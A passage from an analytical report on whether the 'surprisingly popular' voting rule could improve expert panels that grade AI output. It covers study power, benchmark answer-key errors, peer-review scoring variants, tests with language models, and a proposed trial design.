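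### How many questions does a study need?

Prelec and colleagues also simulated 1,000 studies, each with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents. SP was significantly more accurate than the majority in 392 of them, and the majority was never significantly more accurate than SP. So even if the theory were entirely correct, about three in five studies of this size would not show a significant advantage for SP.

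Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If SP's advantage per question stayed the same, a study with 30 respondents would need roughly 130 to 140 questions to reach that level.

Recruiting more people would not fully solve the problem. Suppose SP were infallible and the majority were wrong on 14% of questions, as in the simulations. A 50-question study would contain seven wrong majorities on average. To reach significance in a sign test, SP would have to correct at least six wrong majorities without overturning any correct ones, since five out of five gives a P value of .06. About 28% of such studies would contain fewer than six wrong majorities, so they couldn't show that even a perfect method was better than the majority.

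A study needs far more questions when SP is less reliable. The figures below assume that SP and the majority disagree on 10% of questions and that the study should have an 80% chance of a significant result.

| Share of disagreements in which SP is right | Net gain per 100 questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | about 120 |
| 75% | 5 | about 310 |
| 60% | 2 | about 1,960 |

A study can include this many questions without asking each person to answer them all. In the Melbourne science study, each person judged only 20 of the 100 statements at each level of difficulty. The questions also need to be more varied than the capitals statements.

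Studies can also account separately for the number of questions and the number of respondents. Martinie and colleagues computed confidence intervals for their weighting method by resampling the questions 10,000 times, so the intervals show how much the result depends on which statements were included. Peker resampled the respondents, which shows how much the result depends on who took part. A study of SP in small panels would need to do both.

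*Getting more wisdom from the crowd* offers a test for a similar problem: whether there are enough past judgments to trust a weighted average over a simple one. The test accounts for the number of judgments from each person and the estimated biases, variances and correlations of those judgments, and researchers can use it to plan how much data to collect. It was not designed for SP. To estimate people's biases, an organiser would also need questions with known answers, which SP does not require.

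### Reading null results and small gains

If a 50-question study finds no significant difference, that is weak evidence that SP has no advantage. This result would occur about 61% of the time if SP had the advantage found in the simulations and about 95% of the time if it had none, so it favours "no advantage" by only about 1.6 to 1. The sports studies had more than 50 contests, but a null result from them is similarly weak evidence because their expert subgroups and leads were small.

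Significant results from small studies tend to overstate SP's advantage over a majority vote. With 50 questions, SP reaches significance mostly when luck has added to its real advantage. If that real advantage matched the simulations, the significant results would be correct that SP is better, but they would overstate its advantage by more than half on average.

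## Should panels that grade expert-level AI output use it?

On present evidence, panels should not use the surprisingly popular (SP) rule to decide verdicts. SP needs about 20 respondents to correct even a widespread mistake reliably, and the documented panels have about three graders per item. The majority of graders is also probably right too often for SP to improve on it. SP might still help an organiser choose which disputed items to check again. Nobody seems to have published a test of SP with human experts grading AI output, so this advice is inferred from other subjects. The nearest evidence is the 2017 study of dermatologists, in which SP's lead was not statistically significant.

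### How the panels work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals to compare AI and human work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more deliverables without being told who made them. Each AI model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task and model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

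Nobody has to settle these disagreements, because the results are win rates over many comparisons. SP would be of little use here because it produces a verdict on a single item and assumes that one answer is right, whereas these graders also consider style and layout.

SP is a more natural fit for a panel that checks facts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts reviewed 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing AI models. The experts judged the questions and their answer keys, and a language model later compared each AI answer with the key. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees scored each question from 0 to 5 or marked it "unsure". In a second round, selected reviewers read the first reviewers' comments and scored the question again, and the organisers made the final choice. The guidelines estimated three to five minutes per review, and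 reviewers could skip fully checking a solution if that would take more than five.

Language models also serve as graders. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers, and three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether an AI-written review had found each error. All three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 cases. The researchers gave the judges the full paper for a second look at 34.9% of the planted errors, usually because the first verdicts were uncertain rather than because they conflicted.

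SP needs independent votes, and a second reviewer who has read the first review can't provide one. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports a data-labelling project in which the second reviewer saw the complete first review and could accept, edit or reject it. Second reviewers accepted 673 of the 800 selected reviews unchanged. In three batches, they accepted all 343 records. The first reviewers may have been right, but these figures don't measure how often two people would have reached the same view separately.

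### How often are expert-reviewed answers wrong?

Experts miss errors often enough to matter. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%.

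An AI-assisted review first flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 note in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, which said that people would check them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after the corrections, AI models scored higher but ranked in a similar order. Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical" and did not explain how reviewers had missed them.

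This doesn't show that most reviewers shared a misconception. A mathematician can drop a term from a calculation, and a reviewer who doesn't redo the calculation will miss it. If every reviewer trusts the author, the panel votes unanimously for the wrong answer, and the surprisingly popular rule can't correct a unanimous vote.

The errors in Humanity's Last Exam are similarly ambiguous. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues did their own check of the biology, chemistry and health questions, using several experts per question and replies from the question writers, and estimated the rate at about 18%. The estimate would have been 25% if one dissenting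 expert had been enough to count a question as disputed. They estimated 15.4% for the whole public set.

The organisers' selection method could account for many wrong keys without any shared misconception. They accepted only questions that leading AI models failed, and a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key appears to fail. Suppose 4 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models answer 16 of the other 96 incorrectly. The organisers would then accept all four faulty questions along with the 16 hard ones, so a fifth of the accepted questions would have wrong keys. A reviewer with five minutes per question would catch few of these errors.

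### Has anyone tried it in peer review?

The closest proposal is for scientific peer review. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (Lu and Kong, 2023) describes a method that asks each reviewer to accept or reject a paper and to predict another reviewer's verdict. The method is meant to correct for superficial features that sway reviewers, such as a famous author or a long proof.

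They explain that SP itself doesn't fit. It needs many reviewers and an objectively right answer, and it can't rank two papers if "accept" is surprisingly popular for both. Their alternative gives each paper a score. For three reviewers who don't all agree, it is

score = (v − q) ÷ √[q(1 − q)(a − b)], where q = b ÷ (1 − a + b).

Here v is the share of reviewers who vote to accept, a is the acceptance rate that they predict, and b is the rate that the other reviewers predict. The threshold q is the one an answer has to pass under SP, so the score is positive exactly when SP would choose "accept". The division makes up for careless reviewing. When reviewers are careless, their votes reveal little about one another, so a and b are close together and the score scales up a small surprise.

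An invented example shows how much this can change a ranking:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to accept | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Acceptance rate predicted by those who accept | 80% | 40% |
| Acceptance rate predicted by those who reject | 60% | 10% |
| Threshold q | 75% | 14% |
| Score | −0.43 | +0.99 |

Paper 2 wins with half as many votes. If the two reviewers who rejected it had predicted 30% instead of 10%, its score would have fallen to zero.

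Lu and Kong prove that the method ranks papers correctly with unlimited reviewers who all apply Bayes' rule, and they calculate that it makes fewer errors than average ratings in small groups. Both results assume the same kind of ideal respondent as the original theory of SP, and averaging across only three real reviewers does little to offset bad predictions.

### Does it work with language models?

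*Beyond Majority Voting* found that a majority vote beats SP when the voters are language models, but the comparison is weak evidence about whether SP can catch shared mistakes. The researchers calculated the models' predictions of each other's answers from how often each pair had agreed on other questions, rather than asking the models for predictions. They had first shuffled the answer options so that no option was more likely to be right than another.

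This removes the information that makes SP useful. People predict a high yes vote on the Philadelphia question because the city is famous, and an agreement rate across hundreds of questions can't reflect that. Suppose all the models are equally accurate and any two of them agree on a fraction a of two-option questions. Those who choose an answer then predict a share of a for it, and the rest predict 1 − a. Under SP, an answer wins if its share of the vote exceeds (1 − a) ÷ (2 − 2a), or 50%, so SP gives the same result as a majority vote.

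Majority voting and SP can differ when some models are better than others. In the researchers' simulation, four models were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. On 10,000 questions with two options, the majority was right 85.13% of the time and SP 79.94%. With ten options the gap was smaller, at 95.54% for the majority and 94.40% for SP.

With two options, SP and the majority method differ only on tied votes, because the formulas imply that SP never overturns a three-to-one majority in this simulation. About 21% of the questions produce a two-to-two tie, which the majority method settles by a coin toss. Accurate models agree with others more often, so they predict more support for their own answer, which makes that answer less surprisingly popular. SP therefore usually picks the weaker pair's answer and gets only about a quarter of the ties right.

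The researchers propose inverse surprising popularity, which uses the predictions each model would have made if it had given a different answer. This reverses the effect and favours the stronger pair. With four real models, the inverse rule was right on 73.26% of a set of preferences between AI responses, compared with 72.21% for the majority, and on 90.01% of a general knowledge test, compared with 89.32%. These gains are not evidence for SP, because the inverse rule reverses SP's correction.

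Language models seem to share at least one bias that SP could in principle correct. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) covers 22 models and measures the popularity of each answer option by its Wikipedia page views. When questions used popular wrong options, the models' errors favoured the more popular ones. A measure of this tendency was 66.0%, compared with 49.9% when questions used randomly selected wrong options. This resembles people's mistake about Philadelphia. Some models were nevertheless more accurate when the wrong options were popular, probably because a famous but irrelevant option is easy to rule out.

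A fairer test of SP would ask each model to predict, for each question, what share of the other models will choose each option. This would cost little to run, but the answers from 20 copies of one model would not be independent, and models from different companies may still have learnt the same errors from similar texts.

### When do correct reversals outnumber false ones?

Suppose a panel grades 100 items and its majority is right on 90. Suppose also that SP corrects half of the ten wrong verdicts but overturns 10% of the 90 right ones. The panel gains five right verdicts and loses nine, so it ends up with 86 instead of 90, even though SP is five times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one.

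In general, let e be the share of items on which the majority is wrong, c the share of those errors that SP corrects, and f the share of right verdicts that it overturns. The net gain per item is

ec − (1 − e)f.

This is positive when e > f ÷ (c + f). In the example, the majority must be wrong on more than 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or 16.7%, of the items. If the majority is wrong on 10%, SP must overturn fewer than 5.6% of the right verdicts. The table gives this limit for other cases.

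| Majority wrong on | Limit if SP corrects 25% of errors | Limit if SP corrects 50% | Limit if SP corrects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of items | 1.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 10.7% | 21.4% | 34.3% |

The 42% figure for FrontierMath is the share of problems with errors, and it may include many problems whose errors no reviewer noticed. SP can't correct those, so c and the limit on false reversals would both be close to zero. The figure therefore doesn't establish that expert panels belong well below the bottom row, where SP has plenty of room for mistakes.

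In a small panel, one mistaken dissenter can overturn a correct majority. With three graders, SP overturns a two-to-one vote whenever the three graders' predictions of support for the dissenter's answer add up to less than 100%. If the dissenter expects 40% of graders to agree and the other two each expect 20%, the sum is 80% and SP selects the dissenter's answer.

SP could make a panel's grades much less accurate. Three independent graders who are each right 80% of the time will split on 48% of items, and their majority will be right on 90% of all items. If SP overturned every split vote, the panel would be right on only 61%. Two such graders would agree with each other 68% of the time, close to the 71% that Patwardhan and colleagues found, so this much disagreement is not unusual.

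Suppose the 100 items are pieces of medical advice, and SP's five corrections all stop dangerous answers while its nine false reversals all reject safe ones. SP would then be worthwhile if passing a dangerous answer did more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. But an organiser who mainly wants to stop dangerous answers could reject every answer that at least a quarter of the graders object to, without asking for any predictions.

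### Using SP to choose items for another look

An organiser could keep the majority's verdict for now and send an item for further review when the SP verdict differs. In the example, the two verdicts differ on 14 of the 100 items, and the majority is wrong on five of those. The majority's error rate on the reviewed items is therefore 36%, compared with 10% for items chosen at random.

If another expert settles these 14 items and is right 90% of the time, the panel's total rises from 90 to 93.6. The same expert would add nothing by reviewing 14 random items, because the majority is already right on 90% of those. The review improves the total if the expert is right on more than nine of the 14 items (64%).

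Another grader with the same training might not help much, since the difficult items may mislead her too. If she is right on 40% of the items the majority got wrong and 90% of the others, the total rises only to 91.1. The additional expert should therefore have more time, different training or evidence the first panel lacked.

Predictions may not be the best way to choose which items to review. SP never overturns a unanimous verdict, so in a panel of three, an organiser who sends every split vote for review will catch every error that SP could catch, and more. SP could only reduce the number of items to review. In a panel of 20, nearly every item has a dissenter, so the organiser would have to choose among them. The simplest method is to review the closest votes, and SP would be worth using only if it found more errors than this method in the same number of items.

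Other simple checks can find errors that everyone on the panel missed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-examined every multiple-choice statistics question on which at most one AI model matched the answer key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam, and none among 48 questions from two other exams. Other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question. This check needs no predictions, but it would miss an error that the models share with the person who wrote the key.

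### Written argument

Votes don't show why a dissenter disagrees. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one reviewer knew of decisive evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had overlooked. Once the others have read the paper, the panel doesn't need to infer what it says from surprising vote shares.

Argument also helps to reject bad objections. In their check of the health and science questions, the estimate fell from 25% to 18% when a lone dissent was no longer enough, so more than a quarter of the questions with a dissenter apparently didn't count as disputed. If the fuller process reached the right conclusions, an organiser who automatically sided with the dissenter would have got those questions wrong.

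*CoCoReviewBench* (2026) looked for mistaken reviewer comments in peer review, using the editor's summary of the reviews to decide who was right. Authors' objections exposed a mistake in 75.72% of papers, while conflicts between reviewers did so in 22.13%. The comparison doesn't measure how well each method works for the same effort, because authors have a strong motive to answer every criticism and two reviewers may never discuss the same point. It does suggest that a panel's internal disagreements reveal only some of its mistakes.

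For AI output, the organiser could show the dissenter's reasons to the other graders and ask a second AI system to defend the original answer. The graders in the *GDPval* study already write detailed justifications, so collecting the reasons would take little extra work. The organiser should record each grader's independent vote first, because a persuasive argument can also mislead a panel.

### What it would cost, and the case for better experts

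A prediction takes only a few seconds, but the predictions are useful only with enough graders, and each added grader means more hours of grading. The *GDPval* study used 220 tasks with nine comparisons each, from three graders on each of three attempts. That is 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours at one hour each. With 20 graders per attempt, the total would be 13,200 hours.

Better graders could reduce errors more than SP would, and at lower cost. If three independent graders are each right 80% of the time, their majority is wrong on 10.4% of items. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong on 2.8%, a reduction of nearly three quarters. In the original experiments, SP made about a fifth fewer errors than the majority, even with much larger panels and questions that favoured it.

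The organiser can test graders on items with known answers and give more weight to the votes of those who do better. *Beyond Majority Voting* proves that the best weight for an independent voter on a two-option question is ln[x ÷ (1 − x)], where x is the voter's accuracy. A grader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. In the simulation with four models, this method was right 91.37% of the time, about six percentage points more than an equal vote. That result relied on each model's exact accuracy, which no organiser would know.

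More time per item may matter as much as better graders. Twenty reviewers who spend five minutes each use 100 minutes, enough for one reviewer to work through the solution properly.

Choosing better experts helps least when a whole field holds the same false belief. Three leading specialists may then be as wrong as three ordinary ones, and their accuracy on past questions wouldn't reveal the problem. SP could help if a substantial minority of the field knows the right answer and the rest expect almost everyone to agree with them. Adding someone from a neighbouring field might also work, and wouldn't require the specialists to predict one another's answers.

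### A trial

A trial could settle much of this. It should use items with two possible verdicts, such as "correct" and "incorrect", because SP has no simple form for scales with several grades.

1. Collect items whose right verdicts rest on something stronger than expert opinion, such as a computer-checked proof, a biopsy or a laboratory result. Mix them with ordinary items so that graders can't tell which ones count.
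2. Recruit about 20 graders per item and have them vote without seeing one another's verdicts.
3. Ask each grader to predict the votes of a named group, for example "What percentage of the 20 cardiologists grading this answer will mark it correct?"
4. Before anyone votes, fix the gap between actual and predicted shares that SP must exceed to overturn the majority, such as ten percentage points.
5. Compare SP with a majority vote, an accuracy-weighted vote and the single best grader. Use one set of known items to measure the graders' accuracy and another for the comparison.
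6. Send the items that SP selects to a further expert, along with the same number of items with the closest votes. Don't tell the expert why each item was chosen.
7. Draw random panels of three, five and ten from the 20 graders and repeat the comparison.

Planted errors, like those in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may test graders' careful reading more than their shared false beliefs. Answers that experts once accepted and an audit later corrected would make a more realistic test. The corrected FrontierMath problems are an obvious source. Most are private, so few graders will have seen the corrections, but Epoch AI would have to agree to their use.

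The organiser should also report c and f separately, not just SP's overall accuracy. With the c and f from the 100-item example, SP would get 20 more items per hundred right than the majority in a trial where the majority is wrong on half, but four fewer in everyday use if the majority is wrong on only a tenth.

On the earlier estimate, the trial needs about 310 items with known answers if SP is right in three quarters of its disagreements with the majority. If 20 graders each spend ten minutes per item, the trial will take about 1,030 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. At an hour per item, as for each comparison in the *GDPval* study, it would take 6,200 hours and cost $620,000, so the first trial should use answers that an expert can check quickly.
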